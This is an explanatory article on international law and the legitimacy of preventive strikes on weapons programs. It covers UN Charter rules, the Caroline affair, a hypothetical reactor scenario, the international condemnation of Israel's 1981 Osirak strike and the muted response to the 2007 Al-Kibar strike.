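# International legitimacy of openly declared preventive strikes on weapons programs

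## Preventive strikes, self-defence and legitimacy

In an openly declared preventive strike, one state attacks another state's weapons program when no attack by that other state is imminent, and publicly acknowledges doing so. The usual target is a fixed site such as a nuclear reactor or uranium enrichment plant. The best-known case is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Governments that carry out such strikes normally describe them as self-defence, and other governments have to decide whether to accept that description.

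Judgments of preventive strikes mix legality with legitimacy. Legality depends on rules, above all those of the UN Charter of 1945, while legitimacy depends on whether other states and publics regard the strike as rightful. A strike can break the law and still be fairly widely accepted, so the two need separate evidence.

### The ban on force and its exceptions

Under Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, member states must not use or threaten force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Because those closing words cover other kinds of force too, most lawyers reject the argument that a government may bomb a single building if it takes no land and overthrows nobody. A strike on a reactor is therefore lawful only if it falls under an exception to the ban.

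The UN Charter permits states to use force in two cases, in self-defence and with the authorisation of the Security Council. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" against a member. A state that relies on it must immediately report its measures to the Council, in what lawyers call an Article 51 letter. The right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace.

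The Council authorises force under Chapter VII. It first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It can then order measures short of force, such as cutting off trade or communications (Article 41), and authorise military action if it considers these inadequate (Article 42). Because a threat is enough, the Council need not wait for an attack, or even for an imminent one, so it can lawfully approve the kind of early strike that a single state would struggle to justify. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (Deeks, 2015) describes this power as uncontroverted.

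Getting the votes is difficult because Article 27(3) requires the support of nine of the Council's fifteen members, including all five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Any of the five can veto a decision by voting against it, though by long practice an abstention does not count as a veto. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council acts under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, but not when it acts under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore veto enforcement measures against itself or a friendly state.

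### Must a state wait for the first blow?

Whether Article 51 of the UN Charter permits any force before an armed attack has long been disputed, and the drafters left little guidance. Graham (2024) writes in *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* that the Charter's provisions are often brief and vague, and that neither the Council nor the member states have applied them consistently.

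One school reads Article 51 of the UN Charter literally. Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup, whom Deeks names among its adherents, held that no right of self-defence exists until an armed attack has occurred. They also argued that an actual attack is fairly easy to recognise, whereas a rule based on expected attacks lets each government decide for itself whether its fears justify force and encourages it to bypass the Security Council. If one state may strike because its rival is about to, the rival has a reason to strike even sooner. Yet even Brownlie allowed that a state might sometimes use force against an offensive operation that had not yet reached it.

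The opposing school relies on a different word in Article 51, "inherent". It argues that because the Charter does not impair the inherent right of self-defence, the right survives in its pre-1945 form, which covered imminent attacks. Its main authority is the Caroline affair, a dispute between Britain and the United States over a steamboat destroyed in 1837.

In 1837 Britain faced a rebellion in Canada. Rebels, most of them American citizens, held Navy Island, on the British side of the Niagara River, and a privately owned American steamer, the *Caroline*, supplied them with men and munitions. On 29 December British-Canadian forces crossed to the American shore, set the ship on fire at its dock and sent it over Niagara Falls. The raid killed an American, Amos Durfee. Green's *Docking the Caroline* recounts that the British minister in Washington pleaded "the necessity of self-defense and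 self-preservation", and the dispute slowly subsided. It revived in November 1840, when the New York authorities arrested Alexander McLeod, a Canadian who had boasted of taking part, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *People v. Alexander McLeod, 1841*. Britain answered that the raid was an official act for which no individual was responsible. McLeod was eventually acquitted, but by then the two governments were seriously arguing over whether the raid had been lawful.

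Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote in April 1841 that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It would also have to show that its forces did "nothing unreasonable or excessive". Webster sent the passage again in July 1842 to Lord Ashburton, Britain's special representative, who accepted the principles but insisted that Britain had met them. Webster was writing on behalf of an aggrieved government, which presumably set a standard it thought the attacker could not meet.

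Lawyers have respected the sentence ever since. *The Law of the Day*, a chapter on the affair, groups the sentence's phrases under necessity, proportionality and imminence, the three conditions the subject is still organised around. In the 1938 article *The Caroline and McLeod Cases*, Jennings credited the case with turning self-defence from a political excuse into a legal doctrine.

It is doubtful whether Webster's formula was ever law, and Green collects the objections. States of that period claimed a much looser right of self-preservation. Britain bombarded Copenhagen in 1807 for fear that Napoleon would attack from Denmark, and the United States occupied Amelia Island and invaded Spanish Florida in 1817, claiming self-defence. These actions would probably fail Webster's test. An exchange of letters between two governments also cannot bind all the others. Governments have seldom cited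 the formula since 1945, and although the Nuremberg tribunal relied on it, the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, had not done so when Green wrote. Green concludes that the formula is not itself current law, but that necessity and proportionality certainly are, and that states claiming to act before an attack generally assert that the attack was imminent.

These doubts are a problem for the argument from the word "inherent". If the Charter preserved the right as states practised it in the nineteenth century, that right is far looser than Webster's test, and few lawyers want that result. If state practice since 1945 is what counts, there is little evidence for a right to strike first. The most commonly cited example is Israel's attack on the Egyptian air force in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran. Deeks notes that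 Israel met little criticism for it at the UN. But Israel at first told the Security Council that Egyptian forces had moved against it, so the governments that kept quiet were not clearly endorsing a first strike.

Opinion has nonetheless moved towards allowing anticipatory self-defence, meaning force against an attack that is imminent but has not begun. In 2004 a High-Level Panel advising the UN Secretary-General accepted it, provided that no other means would deflect the attack and the response was proportionate. Deeks judged in 2015 that only a minority still thought a state must wait to be attacked, and that only a minority accepted a right to preventive self-defence. Nicholas Tsagourias observes in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Actions in Syria and the Outer Limits of Self-Defence* (2025) that the International Court of Justice has never decided whether anticipatory self-defence is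 lawful. Marc Weller, in Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force the new normal* (2026), gives a strict version of the rule allowing it, under which the other side must have prepared its military hardware for an immediate attack and decided to launch it.

### One reactor on four dates

In a hypothetical case, country A is hostile to its neighbour, country B, and starts building a reactor that could produce plutonium.

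In May 2031 A pours the concrete for the reactor. If B bombs the site now, it is acting preventively, because it does not know when or how A would attack, or whether A would attack at all. The reactor may be for electricity or research, and A's government may fall before anyone extracts plutonium.

When A loads the fuel in June 2035, the legal position barely changes, because A still has to run the reactor, separate plutonium from the spent fuel, build a weapon and decide to use it. But B's air force faces a very different decision, because bombing a running reactor may scatter radioactive material over the people living near it. The 2004 panel listed this among the arguments that supporters of early action make. B's generals will therefore regard the weeks before fuelling as the last good moment to strike, and B's lawyers will feel pressure to describe the threat as imminent. Israel argued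 along these lines about Osirak. This description confuses the approaching end of B's chance to strike with an approaching attack by A, which is what makes a threat imminent in the ordinary sense.

The hardest date to judge is September 2038, when A assembles a weapon. A could then do enormous harm, possibly with little warning, but several states have kept nuclear weapons for decades without firing them. Under Weller's test, B must still hold back because A has not decided to attack. Deeks describes a more permissive school that would let B act in its last window of opportunity, but only on solid evidence of both intent and capacity. That school would let a state attack a weapons store on concrete intelligence that the owner was about to give terrorists a nuclear weapon, but not on a general worry that the owner might someday do so. B's knowledge of A's plans therefore matters more than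 the existence of the weapon.

On 3 March 2039 A's president orders a missile launch. If B destroys the missile while crews are preparing it, that is a very clear example of anticipatory self-defence. If B shoots the missile down in flight, perhaps half an hour later, it is intercepting an attack that has begun, which even strict readers of Article 51 accept. Bombing the reactor that morning would not stop the missile, so the reactor is the wrong target for a response to the attack in progress. B might later justify hitting it as part of a wider war of self-defence, if that were necessary to end the danger.

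The basic legal problem for strikes on weapons programs is that they are usually safest and most effective early, when the claim of self-defence is weakest. Under the prevailing reading of the Charter, a strike on either of the first two dates is unlawful unless the Security Council has authorised it. The 2004 panel said that a state with good arguments for preventive action should put them to the Council, and that if the Council refuses, there is by definition still time for persuasion, deterrence and containment. Critics reply that a Council with five vetoes may refuse for reasons unrelated to the danger.

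Much of the public argument is hard to follow because people use the word "pre-emptive" in different senses. Tsagourias, in the Lieber Institute article, uses it for force against an imminent attack. Deeks uses it for an intermediate category, where the attack is likely and near but not yet upon the victim. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the US government promised to act "preemptively" against threats "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". That wording covers threats that may be years away, so much of what Washington called pre-emption was prevention.

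### How unwritten law could change

Customary international law, which is unwritten, also governs the use of force, alongside the Charter, which is a treaty. Its rules arise from what states generally do in the belief that law requires or permits it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018) includes the standard account, drawn up by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not last for any particular time. It can consist of words as well as deeds, and sometimes of inaction. The belief needs separate evidence, since states also do many things out of habit or courtesy, such as greeting visiting presidents with red carpets.

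If other states accepted a series of preventive strikes as lawful, a customary right to make them might develop in time. *State silence in international law* (Azaria, 2026) draws on the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, under which custom changes only if the acting state relies on a new right or a new exception and other states accept it. The judgment also works against most attackers who might hope to change the law, because a state that breaks a rule and then appeals to the rule's existing exceptions tends to confirm the rule. A government that bombs a reactor and calls it ordinary self-defence against an imminent attack has not claimed a new right or exception, however implausible its account of the facts.

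The ban on force is also a peremptory norm, one of the few rules that states cannot contract out of. Azaria concludes that changing it requires recognition by the international community as a whole. Azaria's example is a General Assembly debate with universal participation in which a broad and representative group of states makes the same clear claim.

### Illegal but legitimate

The best-known statement that law and legitimacy can diverge concerns a war fought for reasons other than stopping a weapons program. From March to June 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop the repression of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. It was not defending any of its members from attack. In 2000 the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, a panel of experts initiated by the Swedish government, reported that the bombing was illegal because the Security Council had not authorised it, but legitimate because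 diplomacy had run out and the campaign freed most of Kosovo's population from long oppression. The commission was not satisfied with this gap between law and legitimacy, and called for a principled framework to close it.

The commission's members were private experts giving a moral and political judgment, and by "legitimate" they meant that the war was justified. Their opinion does not show whether other governments agreed. The case also did not involve a weapons program, and the people NATO said it was protecting were already suffering, whereas the victims in a preventive case are hypothetical. Still, much of the world might likewise decline to treat a preventive strike as a wrong, even if it broke the Charter.

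The evidence for whether that has happened is what states did and said afterwards, and all of it can mislead.

Votes can be hard to interpret as evidence of legitimacy, even though they look like the most solid kind. In the Security Council, a single veto can defeat a condemnation that fourteen members support, and sponsors who want to avoid a veto may weaken a text until it commits nobody to much. A failed condemnation is ambiguous even without a veto. Two days after NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, the Council rejected a draft demanding that it stop, by twelve votes to three. NATO's supporters have cited this as tacit approval, but refusing to condemn a war is a smaller step than authorising one, and several of the twelve were NATO members. The General Assembly has no veto and includes every UN member state. Its resolutions cannot create customary law by themselves, but they may serve as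 evidence of it, as the UN General Assembly text of 2018 provides. A government may also vote with its regional bloc or trade its vote for something unrelated.

Statements are useful because they can include reasons. A foreign ministry that writes "this attack violated Article 2(4)" has taken a legal position, while one that urges restraint on all sides has probably tried to avoid taking one. According to the Chatham House comment, many governments at the Council responded to the February 2026 attack on Iran by calling for respect for international law without drawing any conclusion about the attack itself. Criticism from a close ally of the attacker is better evidence than condemnation from the target's allies or support from the attacker's, since both of those are predictable. Opinion polls can add evidence about public views, but a respondent who approves of a strike may simply dislike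 the government that suffered it.

Silence is the hardest reaction to interpret. Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2019) found in *Quantum of Silence* that most conduct and most legal positions bearing on the use of force draw no discernible public response, and concluded that no amount of silence has clear doctrinal force. Azaria sets out when silence can nevertheless count as acceptance. The circumstances must call for an objection, which requires, at a minimum, that another state has made a definite and consistent legal claim affecting the silent state's rights. The silent state must know of the claim, or be in a position to know, and be able to respond. A reasonable time must also have passed.

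Those conditions are hard to meet in practice. If an attacker's president, foreign minister and UN ambassador give three different justifications, nobody can tell which of them a silent government has accepted. An Article 51 letter reaches Council members as soon as the attacker submits it, but Azaria argues that one cannot presume other states know of it until the UN Secretariat publishes it in its survey of Council practice. A researcher who reads only the statements of large Western governments can also easily miss a smaller government's protest and wrongly conclude that it stayed silent. Governments also keep quiet for reasons that have little to do with law. Azaria's research group asked government legal advisers about eleven such reasons, and those who replied had between them experienced all eleven.

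Sanctions are a stronger sign of disapproval than a speech because they are costly to impose. Their absence is a much weaker sign of approval, because few countries can afford to punish the United States economically and any permanent member of the Council can veto sanctions against itself. A state might also impose sanctions mainly because it already wanted to weaken a rival.

Practical help can demand as much of a government, and it is often the least visible evidence. A government that opens its airspace to the attacking planes, refuels them or passes on intelligence has done more than most governments that issue statements. It may think the strike rightful, but it may also depend on the attacker for its own security or fear the target more than it respects the rule. Some governments help in private while condemning the strike in public. Under customary law the help counts as practice,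 but it is poor evidence of *opinio juris* unless the government also claims that the strike was lawful.

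## The condemnation of Israel's strike on Osirak in 1981

Governments' reactions to the Osirak raid are easier to interpret than most, because Israel announced the raid the next day and gave a legal justification within a week. More than fifty speakers then took part in the Security Council debate.

France was helping Iraq to build two research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, the larger of which was Tamuz-1, better known as Osirak. On Sunday 7 June 1981, Israeli F-16s and F-15s destroyed Osirak in about two minutes. The reactor was worth $275 million and did not yet contain its fuel. The raid killed four people, including a French technician. Ruys (2018), in *Israel's Airstrike Against Iraq's Osiraq Nuclear Reactor*, calls it the first time that a country openly attacked another's nuclear facilities. Two planes with Iranian markings had attacked the site without success in September 1980.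 Some people suspected that Israel had sent them, which Israel denied.

### The announcement and the Begin doctrine

Israel's government announced the raid on 8 June, and its UN representative, Yehuda Blum, forwarded the text to the Security Council the same day in the *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Government of Israel, 1981). The government said it knew from sources "beyond any doubt" that the reactor was for atomic bombs and that Israel was their target. It said the reactor would start up in early July or early September, after which no Israeli government could bomb it without spreading lethal fallout over Baghdad. It also said that the air force had chosen a Sunday so that the 100 to 150 foreign experts would be away, and wrongly stated that the raid had hurt none of them.

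The letter does not mention self-defence or Article 51. Blum claimed self-defence only when he addressed the Council on 12 June, so the letter is at best an incomplete version of the report Article 51 requires. Uganda later complained that Israel had not reported promptly, which seems unfair given the letter's date.

The announcement ended with a promise that under no circumstances would Israel "allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction" against its people. This became known as the Begin doctrine, after Prime Minister Menachem Begin. Iraq's foreign minister, Saadoon Hammadi, told the Council that Begin had also promised, at a press conference on 10 June, to do everything possible to destroy the reactor again if Iraq rebuilt it. Begin was therefore claiming a standing right to act against any enemy's program at whatever stage Israel thought best, a much broader claim than that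 Israel had faced one emergency.

### Israel's five premises

Blum made most of Israel's case on 12 June, in the first UN Security Council (1981) debate on Iraq's complaint. He argued that Osirak was for making nuclear bombs to use against Israel, that diplomacy had failed, and that a later attack would have exposed Baghdad to radioactive fallout. On 19 June he added that inspections could not be relied on to stop Iraq.

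Blum's evidence that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons was mostly a list of what it had bought or tried to buy. In 1974 Iraq tried to buy a 500-megawatt reactor of a type designed mainly to make plutonium for weapons. When that failed, it bought Osirak instead and insisted on weapons-grade fuel, enriched to 93 per cent, although France later offered a less enriched fuel called Caramel. Iraq had also bought an Italian "hot cell", a laboratory for separating plutonium from irradiated uranium, and was stockpiling natural uranium despite having no power reactors. Blum described two ways Iraq could then make a bomb. It could divert the enriched uranium, since the roughly 80 kilograms France had agreed to supply would make three or four weapons. Or it could put natural uranium around the reactor core, where neutrons would turn some of it into plutonium, and separate enough for about one bomb a year.

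At the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981), on 15 June, the French representative, Leprette, said there were no grounds for believing that Iraq could make a bomb from Osirak's enriched uranium or use the reactor to make plutonium for one. He said Osirak was a copy of a civil research reactor at Saclay in France. Once irradiation began, the enriched uranium would become unsuitable for explosives, and France was delivering it only as the reactor needed it. To make plutonium, Iraq would have to radically alter the installation and handle several tons of dangerously radioactive material, which inspectors would notice at once. Leprette added that a country that wanted a bomb would do better to buy centrifuges or a natural-uranium reactor.

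France had supplied the reactor, so it was hardly neutral. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was more so, and its director general, Sigvard Eklund, conceded more than France had when he spoke at the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981), on 19 June. Eklund said that with natural or depleted uranium around its core, the reactor might produce up to about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, the amount the agency calls one "significant quantity". That is close to Blum's claim of one bomb a year. The main disagreement was over whether Iraq could have produced the plutonium undetected.

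Blum's figures for uranium are shakier. On 12 June he said that 36 kilograms would make one bomb. A week later he cited three French scientists, who had written a memorandum on Osirak that May, as saying that Iraq already had enough for two. According to Eklund, however, France had delivered only about 12 kilograms, and Blum did not explain the difference. His stronger evidence came from that morning's *New York Times*, which quoted an unnamed IAEA official on whether Iraq meant to build nuclear weapons one day: "a lot of people at the agency thought it probably did". Iraq may well have wanted the option of a bomb, but nobody showed the Council that it had begun to make one.

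The case that Israel was the likely target was stronger. Iraq had fought in the wars of 1948, 1967 and 1973, had refused the armistice that Egypt, Lebanon, Jordan and Syria signed in 1949, and still considered itself at war. Its National Charter of February 1980 called Israel a "deformed entity". The most damning quotation in Israel's letter had Saddam Hussein saying that Iraq was building the reactor against Israel alone, but Ruys notes that the remark later proved to be out of context. Hammadi hardly tried to deny Iraq's hostility. He spoke at length about Israel's own nuclear weapons and said that Israel wanted to keep science and technology from the Arabs. But hostility does not amount to a decision to attack, and Iraq could not have decided much about using a weapon that, by Blum's own estimate, it might have by the mid-1980s.

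Much of the debate was about safeguards, the IAEA's system of inspections and accounting. Iraq, unlike Israel, belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept these inspections. Eklund told the UN Security Council that inspectors count the fuel elements and check for dummies, and that they would see a uranium blanket around the core just by looking. They had last inspected the fuel in January 1981 and found nothing missing.

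Blum replied with a list of loopholes, most of them from the French scientists' memorandum:

- Iraq could reject individual inspectors, and since 1976 only Soviet and Hungarian ones had come.
- Osirak would get three or four routine inspections a year, with advance notice.
- Inspectors could look only at what Iraq had declared, so they would miss a secret plant for separating plutonium.
- In November 1980, early in its war with Iran, Iraq had told the IAEA that inspectors could not reach Baghdad for the time being.

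Eklund refuted Israel's claim that its bombs had destroyed a hidden laboratory 40 metres below the reactor, a depth Israel later corrected to four metres. He said that inspectors knew this space well. It held the machinery for the control rods, under a thick concrete slab lined with steel, and Iraq could not have used it to make plutonium.

On the general question, Eklund and Blum were partly addressing different issues. Eklund vouched for Iraq's conduct up to January 1981, while Blum worried about what Iraq might do in a few years, which a clean record cannot settle. But the same doubt applies to other safeguarded research reactors. Hammadi quoted a former French foreign minister as saying that 34 other countries had imported 78 reactors for such purposes. If loopholes in the inspections were enough to justify bombing, a sufficiently frightened neighbour would be justified in bombing many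 of those reactors too.

Blum based his claim that diplomacy had failed on years of appeals to Iraq's suppliers, statements in the General Assembly, and an annual proposal since 1974 for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. Japan answered that Israel could have taken its suspicions to the IAEA. Blum did not say that Israel had ever asked the Security Council to deal with the reactor. Iraq had written to the Council in July 1980 to warn that Israel was preparing an air strike on the reactor.

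Israel's conduct supports its argument about fallout better than its other arguments. Blum said that Israel had spared two smaller reactors in Iraq because they were already running and might release radiation if bombed. Ruys cites Georges Fischer, a French lawyer who wrote about the raid in 1981, as saying that experts disagreed about how much a later strike would have endangered Baghdad. Even if Blum was right, the risk of fallout explains why Israel struck when it did but does not make an Iraqi attack imminent.

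### The legal claim

Blum needed a law of self-defence that did not require an imminent attack, and he asked the Council for one fairly openly. On 12 June he called the raid an "elementary act of self-preservation" and placed it within Article 51. On 19 June he said it was absurd to apply the principles of the *Caroline* affair to a state facing nuclear destruction. He argued that the concept of self-defence had taken on a "new and far wider application" with the nuclear era.

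Blum also relied on legal authorities, chiefly Sir Humphrey Waldock, then president of the International Court of Justice. Waldock had written in 1952 that it would be a "travesty" of the Charter's purposes to make a defending state wait for a first and perhaps fatal blow. At the end of the last meeting another Iraqi delegate, Al-Qaysi, read out the whole passage. In it, Waldock said that a threatened state must first go to the United Nations, and could strike only if the UN's action was "obstructed, delayed or inadequate" and an attack had become manifestly imminent, "within the strict doctrine of the Caroline". Blum had left out these conditions, which weighed against his case.

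Most academic lawyers also condemned the strike. Ruys mentions Neil Kaplan as a rare exception, who accepted that no attack was imminent but thought the danger grave enough to justify the raid. Matt Nydell accepted most of Israel's factual claims. He thought that Israel credibly believed Iraq wanted nuclear weapons and that Israel could not reasonably expect to stop it peacefully. He still found the raid unlawful because its aim was to keep Iraq from gaining political and military power in the future.

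### How other governments answered

Every other state that spoke condemned the raid, but for different legal reasons. One group held that Article 51 permits no force before an armed attack. China told the General Assembly that the Charter was "precise and clear" on the point, and Mexico called it inadmissible to plead self-defence "when no armed attack has taken place". Spain agreed and said that preventive action would let a state act as "judge, party and policeman" towards another.

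Other governments implied that an imminent attack might have been enough to justify self-defence. Sierra Leone rejected a plea of self-defence where no attack "has taken place or is imminent", and Niger objected that Israel had not faced an imminent attack that was "irrefutably proved and demonstrated". Ruys puts the United Kingdom in this group because its representative, Sir Anthony Parsons, told the UN Security Council that there had been "no instant or overwhelming necessity for self-defence". Those are Webster's words from the *Caroline* correspondence, and a government that thought only an actual attack could justify self-defence would hardly need them. But Parsons had just said that the raid was not a response to an armed attack by Iraq, so he may have been giving every objection he had. Uganda certainly did, arguing first that Israel failed the *Caroline* test and then that only an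 armed attack would do.

Both groups objected to preventive force. Sweden warned that Israel's reading of Article 51 could stretch self-defence "almost limitlessly to include all conceivable future dangers, subjectively defined". The European Community also refused to read the article as allowing a strike on a nuclear weapons program that one state merely alleges another has.

Blum dismissed the criticism in advance as the "usual ganging-up on Israel", and he was partly right. Several speakers, such as those from the Soviet Union and East Germany, used the debate mainly to attack Israel and the United States. But Britain, Japan and the European Community did not habitually gang up on Israel, so their criticism is much better evidence of how states judged the strike itself.

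Blum also claimed that several governments were privately relieved by the raid. Parsons replied that this was certainly not true of Britain, and that his government did not believe Iraq could make fissile material for weapons. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher had told the House of Commons that she would have condemned a similar attack on Israel just as completely. Some of Iraq's neighbours may have been relieved, but none of them defended the raid, and private relief does not amount to accepting a legal right to carry out such strikes.

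### What the Council decided

The UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 487* on 19 June 1981. In the preamble, the Council quoted the Charter's ban on force and noted that Iraq had accepted safeguards and that Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

1. The Council strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter. It avoided the word "aggression", which dozens of states had used, and which is also one of the findings that open the way to enforcement under Chapter VII.
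2. It called upon Israel to refrain from "any such acts or threats thereof", wording broad enough to cover Begin's promise to strike again.
3. It described the attack as a serious threat to the entire safeguards regime. Eklund had made the same complaint, that a country outside the treaty had refused to trust the agency's findings and had in effect attacked the inspection system too.
4. It recognised the right of Iraq and all other states to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. This answered Blum's argument that a country with so much oil had no use for it.
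5. It called upon Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards urgently. Israel had no treaty obligation to do so, and Blum retorted that some permanent members had not done it either.
6. It considered Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress", and noted that Israel had acknowledged responsibility. It named no sum and set up no body to assess one.
7. It asked the Secretary-General to keep it informed.

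The Council did not mention Article 51 or self-defence in the resolution. By finding a violation, it necessarily rejected Israel's plea of self-defence, but it did not say whether the plea failed because Iraq had not attacked, because no attack was imminent, or because Israel had not proved its case. Because the resolution left this open, fifteen governments with different views could vote for it, and it is a poor guide to which view prevailed.

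France had asked on 15 June for condemnation, an appeal to stop, and reparation, and the result was close to that. Iraq had wanted mandatory sanctions under Chapter VII, including an end to military aid to Israel from all states, especially the United States.

### The American vote

The United States voted for the resolution but was also the main reason it contained no sanctions. Its representative, Jeane Kirkpatrick, told the UN Security Council that Washington would approve nothing that harmed Israel's basic interests or was "unfairly punitive". Hammadi blamed the American veto for the lack of sanctions. The United States did not cast a veto, but the prospect of one led Iraq to accept a weaker text that could pass.

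The United States condemned the raid on narrow grounds and said little about the doctrine behind it. After the vote, Kirkpatrick explained that the American judgment rested on the conviction that Israel "failed to exhaust peaceful means" of resolving the dispute. She did not say that self-defence requires an armed attack or even an imminent one. She also quoted President Reagan's remark that Israel "might have sincerely believed it was a defensive move", and attached a reservation to the resolution's paragraph on redress.

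The Soviet representative, Troyanovsky, suggested that the United States had helped Israel before the raid as well as protecting it afterwards. He quoted that day's *Washington Post*, which reported that Israel, while considering the raid, had obtained American help in estimating what 2,000-pound bombs would do to a nuclear plant. Kirkpatrick had already denied that Washington encouraged the raid or knew of it beforehand. The report and her denial could both be true, since officials can answer a technical question without knowing its purpose.

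### Harsher texts and their cost to Israel

Other bodies went further than the Council, but their members were less united. A week before Resolution 487, the IAEA's Board of Governors condemned the "premeditated and unjustified attack" by 29 votes to 2, with 3 abstentions. The United States voted against. According to the IAEA's *Telegram dated 12 June 1981 from the Director-General* (1981), the Board also recommended that the agency suspend technical assistance to Israel and that its General Conference, where all members sit, consider suspending Israel's membership rights. That December, a confidential report by the U.S. Department of State (1981) credited Iraq with persuading the Board to act.

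When the General Conference met in September, long consultations failed to produce an agreed text. The ten members of the European Community, including France and Britain, proposed their own draft, the IAEA's *Military Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Research Centre* (1981). The Conference instead voted 51 to 8, with 27 abstentions, for a resolution condemning an "act of aggression".

On 13 November the General Assembly passed resolution 36/27 by 109 votes to 2 (Israel and the United States), with 34 abstentions. The resolution condemned Israel's "aggression", called on all states to stop supplying it with arms, and asked the Security Council for effective enforcement action. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1981) records that the Assembly also asked the Council to investigate Israel's nuclear activities.

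Ruys found no state that expressed support for the raid at any point. The abstentions therefore more probably reflect reluctance to punish Israel or to use the word "aggression" than growing support for Israel between June and November.

The condemnation had few practical consequences for Israel. The Reagan administration held back four F-16 fighters due for delivery that June and extended the hold in July, when Israel bombed Beirut, but released the aircraft in August. The Security Council imposed no sanctions. Blum had promised to treat Resolution 487 "with the respect it deserves", and the UN General Assembly's *Resolution 37/18* (1982), passed a year after the Assembly's first resolution on the raid, still deplored Israel's refusal to comply. Iraq had predicted that a resolution without penalties would encourage Israel to repeat the attack. States plainly rejected the raid in their votes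 and statements. Sanctions provide much weaker evidence of that rejection, in large part because of the American veto.

### Two defences that Israel did not rely on

Because the plea of self-defence was so poorly received, some scholars looked for other grounds to argue that the raid was lawful. Anthony D'Amato, an American international lawyer, agreed that anticipatory self-defence could not justify it. According to Ruys, D'Amato argued instead that Israel had not breached Article 2(4), because it took no territory and left Iraq's government alone.

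Ruys answers that the Charter's drafting history shows a ban meant to cover all force, including small operations, and that the International Court of Justice confirmed this in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. The court rejected Britain's attempt to justify sweeping mines in Albanian waters without Albania's consent. The Security Council also applied the ban to a limited operation in Resolution 487, which quoted Article 2(4) in full and found a clear violation, although the Council knew that Israel had bombed one site and left. D'Amato's reading would also allow Iraq to bomb Dimona, the reactor where Israel was widely believed to make its own plutonium, provided that the Iraqi aircraft left immediately afterwards.

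Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, also defended the raid, but on different grounds. Iraq and Israel had been at war since 1948 and had never signed an armistice, so he argued that the raid was one more operation in an existing war and needed no fresh justification. This argument has some intuitive force because Iraq itself insisted that the war was still on. Yehuda Blum, Israel's ambassador to the UN, complained to the Security Council that Iraq claimed the privileges of war while demanding the protections of peace.

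The Charter does not recognise a "state of war" as an exception to the ban on force. Iraq and Israel had last fought in 1973, and Ruys argues that where active fighting has stopped, the lack of a peace treaty does not suspend Article 2(4). Mexico made a similar argument to the Council, and no state in the debates accepted a state of war as a justification. Blum himself cited Iraq's belligerence as evidence of the danger it posed, but based his legal case on self-defence. He had good reason not to rely on a state of war, because it would have justified Iraqi attacks on Israel as well.

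### Did states reject the doctrine or the evidence?

Ruys ends by asking how much of the condemnation concerned the law and how much concerned the facts. Perhaps governments objected only because Israel had not shown that Iraq was building a bomb. Many emphasized the IAEA's clean reports, and many might have been less severe if Israel had proved that Osirak was a weapons plant. If so, the 1981 condemnation would settle very little about a strike backed by better evidence.

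Ruys thinks this explanation incomplete, and the debates support him. Blum asked the Council to accept not only that Iraq wanted a bomb but also that the right of self-defence had widened in the nuclear age. Israel was openly claiming a wider right, which the International Court of Justice would later treat as necessary for changing customary law, but governments from every region rejected the claim. Many of their objections, such as Sweden's worry about "all conceivable future dangers", would have applied even if inspectors had found a bomb design at Tuwaitha.

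Ruys draws a much more cautious conclusion about force against an imminent attack. He is unconvinced that the law allows it, but he does not read the condemnation as rejecting it, because nobody thought an Iraqi attack was imminent and many governments had no reason to address the point. Those that did address it disagreed with one another, and Ruys speaks of a "crack" in states' *opinio juris*.

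The American explanation for condemning the strike is the hardest to reconcile with a general rejection of preventive force. Kirkpatrick objected that Israel had not tried everything else first. A future attacker could try to answer this objection by taking its evidence to the Security Council and bombing only after the Council failed to act.

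## What changes when the attacker claims the strike

Israel bombed a second reactor 26 years after Osirak, but this time it made no announcement. On 6 September 2007 its aircraft destroyed a building at Al-Kibar, in the Deir al-Zour region of eastern Syria. The Security Council held no debate and adopted no resolution, and few governments protested. Some lawyers took the muted response as a sign that the rule against preventive strikes was loosening. Others replied that a strike nobody claims cannot change the law, even if few states object to it.

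### The Al-Kibar strike and its reception

*The Al-Kibar Strike* (Chachko, 2018) describes the target of Israel's 2007 strike as a nearly finished reactor, of the same type as North Korea's at Yongbyon, that Syria was building secretly with North Korean help. Israel at first admitted nothing, even after the US government confirmed on 11 September 2007 that the air strike had taken place. *Israeli Airstrike in Syria* (Weitz, 2007) reports that on 3 October the Israeli air force acknowledged attacking a military target "deep inside Syria", but the military censor still forbade Israeli journalists to publish what the target was or which forces had hit it. Writers usually date Israel's acknowledgement to March 2018, although it had already made this limited admission in 2007.

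The censor lifted the order in March 2018, and the officials and pilots involved gave interviews. According to the Arms Control Association's *Israel Confirms Syria Reactor Strike* (2018), Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Israel had "prevented Syria from developing nuclear capability" and that its policy remained the same. Nobody offered a legal justification. The only reference to lawyers that Chachko found in the coverage was a brief one, saying that the attorney general had helped draft the government's decision.

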